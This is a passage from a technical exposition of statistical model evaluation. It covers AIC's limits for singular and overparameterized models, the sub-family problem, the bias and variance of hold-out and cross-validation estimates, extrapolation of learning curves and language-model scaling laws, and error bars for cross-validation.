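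They also consider what happens if the analyst doesn't know $\sigma^2$ and estimates it from the residuals of the same fit. With $\mathrm{RSS}$ for the sum of squared residuals, RCp becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{RSS}\,(n-1)}{(n-p)(n-p-1)}$$

Not knowing $\sigma^2$ makes the variance of the estimate about 16 times as large when there are half as many features as data points. Even so, the version for unknown $\sigma^2$ did slightly better than leave-one-out cross-validation in essentially all of Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 data points. It also did well when the truth was nonlinear, where RCp with the known $\sigma^2$ did very poorly. Its correction grows with the residuals, and a wrong model leaves large residuals, so it happens to correct for some of the bias. Rosset and Tibshirani see no general reason why it should correct by the right amount.

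### Where counting parameters fails

Large neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly. Each prediction at a training input then equals the outcome there, so its covariance with that outcome is $\sigma^2$. The degrees of freedom therefore equal $n$, whatever the number of weights, and the estimated same-input error is $2\sigma^2$ for every such network. This estimate is correct, as Turney also proves, but we can't use it to tell a good network from a bad one.

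The least-squares example with 20 features and a peak in its learning curve has the same problem. Its same-input error is $2\sigma^2$ with 5, 13 or 18 training examples, although its error at fresh inputs ranges from $6.7\sigma^2$ to $20\sigma^2$.

AIC has a further problem with networks. Suppose a tiny network predicts $a\tanh(bx)$, but the outcome doesn't depend on $x$ and the best prediction is zero. The network predicts zero whenever $a=0$, whatever $b$ is, so there is no single best $\beta^*$. The log-likelihood has no curvature along the line $a=0$, so $J$ has no inverse. Statisticians call such models *singular*. Gelman and colleagues count mixtures of distributions and many overparameterised models among them. For singular models, the average of $Q$ need not be $k$, even with unlimited data.

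One replacement is the *widely applicable information criterion*, or WAIC, which Sumio Watanabe proposed in 2010. It averages the predictions over the posterior distribution, the probabilities that a Bayesian assigns to the parameter values after seeing the data. In place of $k$, it uses the posterior variance of each data point's log-probability, summed over the data points. A parameter that has no effect on the predictions adds nothing to this sum. Watanabe's theory justifies WAIC even when $J$ has no inverse. However, WAIC estimates the accuracy of the averaged prediction, not that of a network trained once in the usual way. The posterior is also very hard to compute for a network with billions of weights.

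Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, keep the idea of degrees of freedom but tie it to fresh inputs. They ask how many features $d$ an ordinary least-squares model would need, in a world where it is correct, to have the same optimism at fresh inputs as the model in question. The answer solves

$$\frac{\text{optimism}}{\sigma^2}=\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

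Suppose two networks fit 100 training points perfectly, and their errors on new data are $1.5\sigma^2$ and $3\sigma^2$. Both have 100 classical degrees of freedom, but on the new measure they have about 50 and 69. Patil and colleagues illustrate the new measure with least squares on 100 points and up to 300 features, using the smallest coefficients that fit. The best predictor had more features than data points but a fairly low complexity on the new measure. A version of the measure that reflects only how readily a model fits pure noise fell steadily as they added features beyond 100.

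This measure describes complexity better than a parameter count does, but it can't replace AIC as an estimator of accuracy, because calculating it already requires an estimate of the error at fresh inputs. Patil and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to get that estimate.

### Simplicity and the sub-family problem

Scientists tend to prefer simple theories, and it is hard to justify this without assuming that nature is simple. Forster and Sober argued in 1994 that Akaike had found a way to do so. For prediction, an extra parameter is worth having only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one unit, which gives a reason to distrust theories that people have adjusted to fit the data.

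Forster and Sober also raised a difficulty for their own argument, which they call the *sub-family problem*. Suppose 20 outcomes have a mean of 0.31. The sample-mean model has one parameter, so its AIC penalty is 2. A model that always predicts 0.31 fits the data equally well but has no adjustable parameters, so its penalty is 0. In the same way, we can take the best-fitting member of the largest family being compared and treat it as its own family. This one-member family then has the lowest AIC, and simplicity no longer affects the choice. The trick for cheating AIC in *Simplicity in Model Selection* is the same move applied to a single parameter.

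Forster and Sober's solution is that an estimator can be unbiased even when we know a particular estimate is off. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 7 kg, and we toss a coin and add 10 kg for heads or subtract 10 kg for tails. The procedure is unbiased over many repetitions, but someone who has seen the coin land heads knows 17 kg is too high. Forster and Sober call such an estimate *epistemically biased*, and they argue that the AIC score of a very simple family that lies very close to the data is biased in this way.

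In *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, a reply in *Philosophy of Science*, Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) object that this argument seems to rule out too much. Suppose a theory had predicted 0.31 before anyone collected the data. The model would be just as simple and fit just as well, but its excellent score would now be strong evidence that it will predict well.

The two cases differ in what the analyst would have done with different data. If 0.31 came from a theory, the analyst would have scored 0.31 again, and AIC is right on average. If 0.31 came from the data, the analyst would have scored whatever number fitted the new data best, and the score from that procedure is too favourable on average by exactly the penalty the analyst avoided.

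Fatollahi and Alishahi checked this with 10 million simulated data sets of 100 points each. When they treated the best-fitting cubic curve from each data set as a separate model, its score overstated its accuracy by an average of 4.00 units of log-likelihood, one for each of the four coefficients. They then fixed one cubic in advance and looked only at the data sets where the best-fitting cubic was close to it. The fixed curve beat the cubic family by 3.22 units on average, and only 0.43 of this was error.

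Fatollahi and Alishahi draw a general rule from this: analysts should compare only models that they have a positive reason to consider independently of the data. This rule is stricter than unbiasedness requires, since AIC would be right on average even for a constant chosen at random before the data were seen. Requiring a reason helps because it keeps the list of candidates short. If the analyst enters "always predict $c$" as a separate model for every number $c$, the lowest score goes to $c=\bar Y_n$, so the analyst selects the sample mean without the penalty for estimating it. But a long list can cause trouble even when there is a good reason for every model on it, because the lowest of many unbiased scores is too low on average.

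## Splitting the data: hold-out, cross-validation and unbiased estimation

An analyst can estimate predictive accuracy by splitting the data, without the likelihood or parameter count that Akaike's criterion requires. The analyst fits the model to some of the data, scores the fitted predictor on the rest, and takes the average loss as the estimate. This works with any loss and any model, including a random forest or a neural network, because the analyst only needs to be able to run the fitting procedure.

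### Ways to split

The simplest procedure, *hold-out*, splits the data once, for example into 80 house sales for fitting and 20 for testing. A different choice of 20 would give a different estimate.

In *K-fold cross-validation* the analyst divides the data into $K$ parts of equal size, called folds. The analyst then fits the model $K$ times, each time leaving out a different fold and testing the model on it, and the estimate is the average of the $K$ scores. With five folds and 100 sales, the analyst fits five lines, each to 80 sales, and every sale gets one prediction from a line fitted without it.

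*Leave-one-out* makes every data point its own fold, so 100 sales require 100 fits. *Leave-p-out* uses every possible set of $p$ points as a test set. *Model validation in machine learning*, a 2026 guide, puts the number of fits for 100 points and $p=2$ at 4,950. For $p=20$ it would be about $5\times10^{20}$, so analysts usually use a random sample of the splits.

A few models have shortcuts for computing the leave-p-out error. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common label among the $k$ training points closest to the new one. To find its leave-p-out error at some point, we only need to count how often each nearby point would be among the $k$ closest that remain in the training set. Celisse and Mary-Huard (2015), in *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk*, use this to reduce the computing time so that it is proportional to $p$ times the number of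 data points. Celisse (2014), in *Optimal Cross-Validation in Density Estimation with the L2-Loss*, gives similar formulas for histograms and related estimates of a probability density.

Hold-out is the oldest of these procedures. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces it to a 1931 psychology paper by Larson. Larson's reason, which Lei quotes, was that people ordinarily use a regression equation on "data other than those from which it was derived". In the 1960s several statisticians used early forms of leave-one-out to measure the error rates of classification rules, and Mosteller and Tukey described the method clearly in 1968. Stone and Allen in 1974 and Geisser in 1975 independently introduced it as a general method. Geisser also proposed K-fold cross-validation as an alternative that requires less computation.

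According to Arlot and Celisse, statisticians at first used these procedures only to estimate the error of a given model. The idea of using them to choose between models came up in 1973 and 1974, and Stone was the first to study leave-one-out for that purpose.

### Unbiased for a smaller training set

Suppose we train on $n$ of the $N$ data points and test on one of the others. The test point is independent of the fitted predictor and has the same distribution as any new data point, so its expected loss is $R_n(M,\theta)$. An average of such losses has the same expectation, even if the training sets overlap, because the expectation of an average doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent.

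So all four procedures are exactly unbiased, in every world and at every sample size, but for the size of the training sets they use. Five folds on 100 points give an unbiased estimate of $R_{80}$, not of $R_{100}$. The table shows the difference for least squares with 20 normal features and a linear truth, where the expected error at the full size is 1.253 in units of $\sigma^2$:

| Procedure on 100 points | Fits | Training size | Mean of the estimate |
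|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, half the data | 1 | 50 | 1.690 |
| Hold-out, 20 test points | 1 | 80 | 1.339 |
| Five folds | 5 | 80 | 1.339 |
| Leave-20-out | $5\times10^{20}$ | 80 | 1.339 |
| Ten folds | 10 | 90 | 1.290 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 | 1.256 |

More splits of the same size don't change the mean. They reduce the variance, which also matters when choosing $K$.

If the learning curve falls, the estimate is too high on average for the full sample size, so it is at least cautious. If the curve rises, the estimate is too low on average. In the earlier example of least squares with 20 features, where the learning curve has a peak, three folds on 18 data points train on 12 points each and give an average estimate of $6.7\sigma^2$, while the model's expected error with all 18 points is $20\sigma^2$. With 25 points, the expected error is $6\sigma^2$, but five folds train on 20 points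 each, where the expected error is infinite.

The argument also requires that the test points play no part in the fit. Many analyses start by filling in missing values, for instance with the average of the known ones. If the analyst computes that average from all the data, the test points have influenced the predictor, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Yan and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier database of learning curves. For one version of their own database, they repeated every preparatory step on the training data alone. They deliberately skipped this precaution in another version, meant for users who only want to compare models quickly on data they already have.

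We can check the training size on the sample-mean model, whose leave-one-out estimate is $\frac{N}{N-1}s^2$. Since the sample variance $s^2$ has mean $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\frac{N}{N-1}s^2\Big]=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{N-1}\Big)=R_{N-1}(M,\theta)$$

The small upward bias of this estimate, 0.003 at $N=20$ and $\sigma=1$, is the difference between $R_{19}$ and $R_{20}$.

In 1989, Burman proposed a correction for estimating the error at the full sample size when computation allows only a few folds. It adds the training error of the predictor fitted to all the data, then subtracts the average error of the $K$ fold predictors on that same full data set. For the sample mean with 20 outcomes and five folds, the uncorrected estimate averages 1.0625. The two other terms average 0.9500 and 0.9625, so the corrected estimate averages 1.0500, exactly $R_{20}$. For least squares in linear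 regression, Arlot and Celisse report the weaker result that the corrected estimate is asymptotically unbiased.

### The least variable unbiased estimate

With 100 data points, hold-out with 20 test points, five-fold cross-validation and leave-20-out cross-validation all give unbiased estimates of $R_{80}$. We can use classical theory to find which unbiased estimate has the smallest variance.

$R_n(M,\theta)$ is the expectation of a function of $n+1$ IID data points, of which $n$ are for training and one is for testing. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied all quantities that are expectations of a function of some fixed number $m$ of data points. To estimate one, we take a function $h$ of $m$ points that has the right expectation and doesn't depend on their order. We then apply it to every set of $m$ points in the data and average:

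$$U=\binom{N}{m}^{-1}\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_m}h(Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_m})$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th data point. An estimator of this form is a *U-statistic*, and $h$ is its *kernel*. For example, the kernel $(y_1-y_2)^2/2$ has the variance $\sigma^2$ as its mean, and averaging it over all pairs of outcomes gives the sample variance $s^2$ (Ferguson, 2005, *U-Statistics*).

The kernel for $R_n$ is the leave-one-out estimate computed on $n+1$ points. Celisse and Mary-Huard prove that the resulting U-statistic is the leave-p-out estimate with $p=N-n$.

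Suppose four houses sold for 1, 2, 3 and 6 thousand dollars above the asking price, and we want $R_2$ for the sample-mean model under squared loss. We can split four houses into two folds of two in three ways:

| Folds | Two-fold estimate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 6 | 10.25 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 6 | 6.50 |
| 1, 6 and 2, 3 | 4.25 |

The data are the same each time, so the differences come only from the choice of folds. Leave-two-out averages the estimates from all these splits, which gives 7. This model doesn't need to be refitted for each split, because the leave-p-out estimate is always $(1+1/n)\,s^2$. The four outcomes have a sample variance of $14/3$, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 7 again.

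Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, proved that averaging over everything in this way gives the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator, provided $\Theta$ is rich enough. The proof has two steps. First, because the data are IID, an unbiased estimator has the same mean and variance for every ordering of the data. Averaging it over all orderings keeps the mean and can't increase the variance, because an average of quantities with equal variance never varies more than each of them does. We therefore lose nothing by considering only symmetric estimators, those that ignore the order of the data.

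The second step is to show that only one symmetric unbiased estimator exists. If there were two, their difference would have mean zero in every world of $\Theta$. In a world where the data can take only finitely many values, that mean is a polynomial in the probabilities of those values. This polynomial is zero for all possible probabilities only if every coefficient is zero, in which case the two estimators give the same value on every data set.

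Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, applied this theory to prediction error. They estimate the difference in error rate between two classifiers, and setting the second error to zero covers a single model. Their conditions are:

- The fitting procedure involves no chance and ignores the order of the training points.
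- The loss is bounded, as it is when it can only be 0 or 1.
- $\Theta$ includes all purely discontinuous distributions, meaning those that put all their probability on separate values.
- No function of fewer than $n+1$ data points has $R_n$ as its expectation in every world.

They expect only "irrelevant artificial counterexamples" to violate the last condition, such as a model that ignores part of its training data. But the sample-mean model also violates it under squared loss. Its expected error is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, and two data points are enough to estimate $\sigma^2$ without bias, whatever $n$ is. The least-variance result still holds because neither step of its proof uses this condition.

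Under these conditions, leave-p-out has strictly smaller variance than K-fold cross-validation with the same training size, except for leave-one-out, where the two are identical. Running $5\times10^{20}$ fits is impractical, but Fuchs and colleagues show that a large enough random sample of splits can approximate the full average as closely as needed.

The condition on $\Theta$ matters more. An analyst who knows that $\sigma=1$ can report $1+1/n$ for the sample-mean model without looking at the data. This estimate is unbiased in every world the analyst considers possible and has zero variance. The version of $C_p$ corrected for fresh inputs also relies on assumptions about the features and the noise, so it can be more precise than leave-one-out without contradicting Halmos. Analysts who assume almost nothing about the world have no such alternative.

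The theorem also does not cover biased estimators. For normal data, dividing the sum of squares by $N+1$ instead of $N-1$ underestimates the sample-mean model's error on average, but with 20 outcomes this estimate has a mean squared error about 10% lower than that of the unbiased estimate.

### Why the full sample size is out of reach

Leave-one-out estimates $R_{N-1}$, but the analyst will usually train the final predictor on all $N$ points. An unbiased estimate of $R_N$ would be more useful, but the construction above needs $N+1$ points, and for many models no other construction works with only $N$.

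A coin that lands heads with probability $p$ is enough to show this. The model predicts whichever side came up more often in the training flips, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction. After three flips it predicts heads with probability $q=3p^2-2p^3$. It is wrong if it predicts heads and tails comes up, or the reverse, so

$$R_3=q(1-p)+(1-q)p=p+3p^2-8p^3+4p^4$$

At $p=0.3$ this is 0.386. Any estimator that uses three flips assigns a number to each of the eight possible sequences. A sequence with $h$ heads has probability $p^h(1-p)^{3-h}$, so the estimator's mean is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most three. $R_3$ has degree four, so the two can agree for at most four values of $p$, and no estimator from three flips is unbiased for every $p$.

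A fourth flip solves the problem. Leave-one-out on four flips gives 0 if all four are the same, 1/4 if one differs from the rest, and 1 if there are two of each. The expected value of this estimate is exactly $R_3$.

With only three flips, leave-one-out trains on two and has to break ties at random. The mean of its estimate is $2p-2p^2$, or 0.420 at $p=0.3$. Its bias as an estimate of $R_3$ is never negative and is largest, at 1/16, when $p$ is about 0.15 or 0.85. A classical result of Chebyshev on approximating polynomials implies that every estimator from three flips has a bias of at least 1/32 in absolute value for some $p$. Subtracting 1/32 from the leave-one-out estimate reduces its largest bias to this minimum, but the estimated error rate is then negative whenever all three flips agree.

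In general, a function of $p$ can be estimated without bias from $N$ flips exactly when it is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $N$ or less. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, gives a short proof and credits the result to Halmos. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proves a similar limit for data with more than two possible values.

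This limit does not apply to the sample-mean model under squared loss. The estimate $(1+1/N)\,s^2$ is unbiased for $R_N$, and replacing $N$ in the factor with 500 gives an unbiased estimate of $R_{500}$ from the same data, because $\sigma^2$ is the only unknown in the formula for $R_N$. For the majority rule, the degree of the polynomial rises from each odd training size to the next, so an unbiased estimate requires more flips.

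With unlimited data, the majority rule would predict the more likely side of the coin, and its error would be the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This error has a corner at $p = 1/2$, so it isn't a polynomial in $p$, and no finite number of flips allows an unbiased estimate of it. *V-ECE* uses the same reasoning for the distance between $p$ and $1/2$.

### Training sets larger than the data

A firm with 47 sales may want to know how its model would do with 500. Splitting the data gives unbiased estimates for training sizes up to 46. To go further, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the learning curve. A common choice is a *power law*,

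$$R_n\approx a+b\,n^{-c}$$

The analyst fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the estimates at small sizes and uses the fitted curve to predict the error at a larger size. The constant $a$ is the error that the model approaches with unlimited data. The sample-mean model follows this form exactly, with $a=b=\sigma^2$ and $c=1$.

Psychologists fitted curves to learning data long before anyone applied the method to computers. Kadie mentions a 1919 study that tried 40 curve shapes on data from people learning to type. With 218 examples, Kadie's program nearly matched the 78.8% accuracy that Kadie had forecast from a fitted learning curve. From the same curve, Kadie forecast 86.2% accuracy with unlimited examples, which no experiment can check directly.

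Extrapolating a learning curve can be inaccurate even when its early values are known exactly. For least squares with 20 features, the expected errors at 25, 50 and 100 examples are 6, 1.690 and 1.253 in units of $\sigma^2$. The power law through these three points gives 1.209 at 200 examples, where the true value is 1.112, and it levels off at 1.204, although the true curve falls to 1. Fitting the power law to larger samples helps. With the values at 50, 100 and 200 examples, it gives 1.066 at 400, where the true value is 1.053. But if the curve peaks later, a forecast from the falling part before the peak can fail completely.

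Viering and Loog conclude that many real learning curves look like a power law or an exponential, but that no single form fits them all. Yan and colleagues confirmed that standard formulas fit much worse on curves that rise or bend the wrong way. They also cite earlier work in which picking the model that was ahead at the largest size tried so far was often as good a way to find the best model at the full size as extrapolating fitted curves. In medicine, researchers use fitted curves to plan how many patients they need for a prediction model. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of these forecasts as variable and reports better results when researchers add similar data from elsewhere.

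### Scaling laws

The most expensive forecasts of this kind concern large language models. Before paying for a big training run, a developer trains many small networks and fits a formula, called a *scaling law*, that predicts the loss of larger ones. The best-known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. For a network with $w$ weights trained on $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

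$$L(w,n)=E+\frac{A}{w^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}$$

The developer fits the five constants to the small runs. With the network size fixed, the fitted formula is a power-law learning curve in $n$. The loss is usually the negative log-probability of the next token.

Unlike in the learning curves above, successive tokens in a text aren't independent, and each measured loss usually comes from a single training run.

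Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how far such forecasts miss. They used two grids of training runs, one with 404 combinations of network size and data size and one of their own with 134. They fitted each law to part of a grid and forecast the loss of runs with both larger networks and more data. They compared the Chinchilla law with a version of their own, the Skaling law, which raises the sum of the last two terms to a power $k$. This lets the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the network. These are the average misses, as a percentage of the measured loss:

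| Law and the runs used to fit it | First grid | Their own grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, full range of runs | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Skaling, full range of runs | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Chinchilla, cheap runs only | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Skaling, cheap runs only | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The averages cover only seven large runs for the first grid and three for the second. Still, the second column shows that a good fit does not guarantee accurate predictions for larger runs. Both laws were off by less than 1% on average within the range of the fitted runs. On the three large runs, which used about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, the Chinchilla law's error was seven times the Skaling law's.

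A law's accuracy also depends on how the analyst fits it. The first grid comes from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which proposed a more flexible law called Farseer and reported an average error of 0.50% on larger runs, including a network with 25 billion weights. When Videau and colleagues fitted Farseer with their own procedure, its error was 2.4% on the large runs of that grid and 4.0% on the large runs of their own grid.

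Forecasts in a narrower field have been more accurate over a larger extrapolation. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks for particle physics, then trained five larger networks with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. The fit used only the best run at each size, chosen from several learning rates and seeds, so the curve describes the lowest error among several attempts, which is lower than the expected error of a single one.

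A forecast of the loss can be off by a small percentage overall but by a large percentage of the part that training can reduce, because the rest of the loss is a floor that no amount of training removes. If the floor is 80% of the loss, a forecast error of 1% of the total is 5% of the reducible part. In the least-squares example, the forecast for 200 examples was only 9% too high, but it put the reducible part at 0.209 when it was actually 0.112.

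Developers often care more about benchmark scores than about the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecast benchmark accuracy directly, for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit, with an average error of less than 3 percentage points. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy.

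Forecasts get less certain the further they extrapolate, even if the power law is correct. Suppose the estimated exponent is too high by 0.02 and the curve is right at the largest size tried. At 100 times that size, the forecast of the avoidable loss is 9% too low, and at 10,000 times it is 17% too low. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the floor must also be estimated, and its errors are correlated with errors in the exponent. It recommends keeping some of the larger pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. This tests the curve only up to the size of those runs, and a later change in the training method or the data can change the curve.

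## How much cross-validation estimates vary, and how to put error bars on them

Suppose the majority rule, which predicts the more common side in its training flips, is again trained on flips of a fair coin, this time 100 of them. Whatever it predicts, it will be wrong on half of all new flips, so a good estimate of its error is close to 50%. But in the 8% of samples with exactly 50 heads, leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the error at 100%. Leaving out a head leaves 49 heads and 50 tails, so the rule predicts tails and gets the missing flip wrong. Leaving out a tail makes it predict heads, which is also wrong.

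In all other samples, the estimate is the share of the less common side, for example 47% after 53 heads in 100 flips. The estimates average exactly 50%, so they are unbiased, but their standard deviation is 15 percentage points. If we tested a fixed prediction on 100 separate flips, the standard deviation would be 5 points.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, derive an exact formula for this rule with any number of folds. For 100 flips it gives:

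| Folds | Standard deviation of the estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 8.9 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 15.0 |

Even the training error is a better estimate than leave-one-out here. It is always slightly too low, but it is typically only 5 points away from 50%.

### Why the held-out losses are correlated

In cross-validation, every data point tests one predictor and helps train the predictors that the other folds test. With the majority rule, holding out a head to test on tips the training set towards tails, and vice versa, which makes a wrong prediction more likely. In a tied sample of 100 flips, this makes all 100 tests fail together.

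The same thing happens more mildly with other models. The same line predicts two houses in the same fold, so if that line is poor, both losses tend to be high. Houses in different folds have different lines, but those lines share most of their training data, and each house is in the training data for the line that predicts the other.

Let $c_0$ be the variance of a single held-out loss, $c_1$ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and $c_2$ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the K-fold estimate is then

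$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac1N\Big[c_0+\Big(\frac NK-1\Big)c_1+\Big(N-\frac NK\Big)c_2\Big]$$

If the losses were independent, the variance would be just $c_0/N$. But each loss can be correlated with $N-1$ others, so even tiny correlations add up. With 100 data points, an average correlation of 0.01 between the losses doubles the variance.

### An exact identity for the variance

This formula does not show how the covariances depend on the model or on how we split the data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive this dependence in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* by following each data point through its two roles.

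A point's *validation influence* is the loss on that point, averaged over training sets of size $n$. Its *training influence* is $n$ times the change in the model's expected error when the training set includes that point. A house with a very unusual price has a large validation influence because most fitted lines predict it badly. It may also have a large training influence because it pulls the fitted line away from the other houses. Let $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ be the variances of the validation and training influences across data points, and $\gamma$ their covariance.

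The way we split the data determines how much each point counts. Let $v_i$ be point $i$'s share of all the tests and $w_i$ its share of all the training. If every training set has the same size and the fit ignores the order of the data, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\sigma_V^2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i v_i^2+\sigma_T^2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i^2+2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i v_iw_i+\text{joint effects}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random splits. The joint effects are the part of the variance that comes from two or more points acting together. O'Connell and Speiser give a formula for them as well, so the identity is exact at every sample size. For many models they are small compared with the other terms once there is enough data.

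We can also divide the variance into *sampling variance* and *split noise*. Sampling variance comes from which data we happened to draw. It is what would remain if we averaged the estimate over every possible split, as leave-p-out does, and it is the same for every procedure with the same training size. Split noise comes from how we happened to divide the data.

K-fold cross-validation uses every point exactly once for testing and exactly $K-1$ times for training, so $v_i$ and $w_i$ are both $1/N$ however the data are divided into folds. The first three terms then add up to $(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/N$ and contain no split noise. Independent random splits use the points unevenly. After five such splits that each hold out a fifth of the data, about a third of the points have never been used for testing, while others have been used two or three times.

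For the model that predicts the sample mean, the joint effects stop at pairs and we can calculate everything. These are the variances for 20 normal outcomes with $\sigma=1$:

| Procedure | Training size | Sampling variance | Split noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds | 10 | 0.1274 | 0.0426 | 0.1700 |
| Five random splits | 16 | 0.1188 | 0.0903 | 0.2091 |
| Five folds | 16 | 0.1188 | 0.0050 | 0.1238 |
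| Ten folds | 18 | 0.1173 | 0.0013 | 0.1186 |
| Leave-one-out | 19 | 0.1166 | 0 | 0.1166 |

Five-fold cross-validation and five random splits both require five fits, but the random splits have 18 times as much split noise. The folds still have a little because chance determines which pairs of points share a fold.

Leave-one-out has no split noise, since there is only one way to split the data. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that it varies least of all K-fold procedures, up to very small terms, if the joint effects are small enough and the sampling variance does not rise with the training size. Under one further condition on the joint effects, using a fixed number of fits for more folds is also better than repeating the procedure with fewer folds. In the example, where both methods take 20 fits, the average of four runs of five-fold cross-validation has a variance of 0.1201, while leave-one-out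 has a variance of 0.1166.

This contradicts the common belief that leave-one-out varies a lot because its training sets overlap so much. Overlap does make the losses covary, but O'Connell and Speiser show that, apart from joint effects, the covariances add up to $(\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/N$ for any number of folds $K$, and that $\sigma_T^2$ and $\gamma$ hardly depend on $K$ in large samples.

They checked the identity by simulating a method that predicts from a weighted average of nearby points. Across 51 combinations of design, metric and sample size, the measured variance was between 0.99 and 1.06 times the predicted variance. With 250 data points and squared error, the variance fell steadily from two-fold cross-validation to leave-one-out.

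The advice changes for metrics that compare pairs of data points, such as the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. Ordinary K-fold compares only patients in the same fold, so ten folds use a tenth of the possible pairs, and more folds mean more split noise. In the simulations, five folds gave a less variable AUC than ten at every sample size.

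### Worst cases

For the majority rule on a fair coin, leave-one-out is the worst choice and two folds are the best. The identity still holds, but nearly all the variance is in the joint effects. Apart from ties in the training set, knowing one flip doesn't help us judge whether a predictor trained on other flips will get it right, and no single training flip changes the expected error from 50%. The sampling variance also rises steeply with the size of the training set, so O'Connell and Speiser's condition fails. They consider such a rise counterintuitive and not typical of a well-behaved learner.

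Nachum and colleagues show that this failure is not peculiar to one odd model. Take any rule that picks the predictor with the lowest training error from some family, where the loss is 0 or 1 and at least two predictors in the family disagree about some input. Now consider a world in which every data point has that input and a fair coin decides which of the two answers is correct. To minimize the training error, the rule has to choose the answer that occurred more often, so it becomes the majority rule. Hence, for some constant $c>0$,

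$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\hat R-R(\hat f_N,\theta))^2\big]\;\ge\;c\,\frac{\sqrt K}{N}$$

An independent test set of $N$ points would give a mean squared error of order $1/N$. With leave-one-out, $K=N$ and the bound becomes $c/\sqrt N$, so in the worst case halving the typical error takes about 16 times as much data. On 1,600 fair coin flips, the leave-one-out estimate has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for an estimate from 1,600 separate flips. Even with two folds, the best choice here, the mean squared error in large samples is $1+2/\pi \approx 1.64$ times that of a separate test set of size $N$.

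*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) constructs a rule for which cross-validation is less accurate. The rule counts the heads and switches its prediction each time the count passes another multiple of $\sqrt{N/K}$. The mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate is then of order $K/N$, the same order as testing on a single fold. With ten large folds of fair flips, cross-validation has about a quarter of the mean squared error of a single fold, whereas ten independent folds would have a tenth. The rule is artificial, and it does not minimize training error.

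Their 2025 paper also has an example where more folds are better. The outcome is a noiseless linear function of $d$ inputs, modulo a large prime. A model of the same form recovers the function almost perfectly from slightly more than $d$ examples, but with fewer than $d$ it predicts hardly better than chance. Suppose $d=90$ and $N=100$. The predictor fitted to all the data is almost certainly perfect. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80 examples at a time and gives an estimated error near 100%, while leave-one-out trains on 99 and gives an estimate near zero.

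The two groups give different advice about the number of folds partly because they measure different things. O'Connell and Speiser study how much the estimate varies around its own mean, $R_n(M,\theta)$. Nachum and colleagues measure how far the estimate is from the error of the predictor fitted to all $N$ points. That distance also includes the effect of training on fewer points, which is the only problem in the linear example.

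With the fair coin, however, both targets are 50%, so the results disagree only because their assumptions differ. O'Connell and Speiser assume conditions that rule out large joint effects. Nachum and colleagues allow the worst-case data distribution at every sample size, which for the majority rule is a fair coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, ties in 100 flips are so rare that the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points with either five folds or leave-one-out.

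An analyst rarely knows which situation applies. For regression with squared error, I would use as many folds as computing time allows. For a classifier that might be close to switching its prediction, five or ten folds are safer. In the two examples with tables above, using five folds instead of the best number raises the standard deviation by only about 10% for the majority rule and 3% for the sample mean.

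### Error bars from a single run

Most analysts who put an error bar on a cross-validation estimate treat the $N$ held-out losses as independent. They divide the standard deviation of the losses by $\sqrt N$ to get a standard error, then add and subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a 90% interval. When the 100 flips split evenly between heads and tails, every loss is 1, so the standard deviation is zero and the analyst reports an error of 100% with no uncertainty.

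In a more realistic example, Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected a yes-or-no outcome, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The true variance of the estimate was about 2.65 times what the usual formula gave, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. An average correlation of just 0.02 between the losses is enough to cause this.

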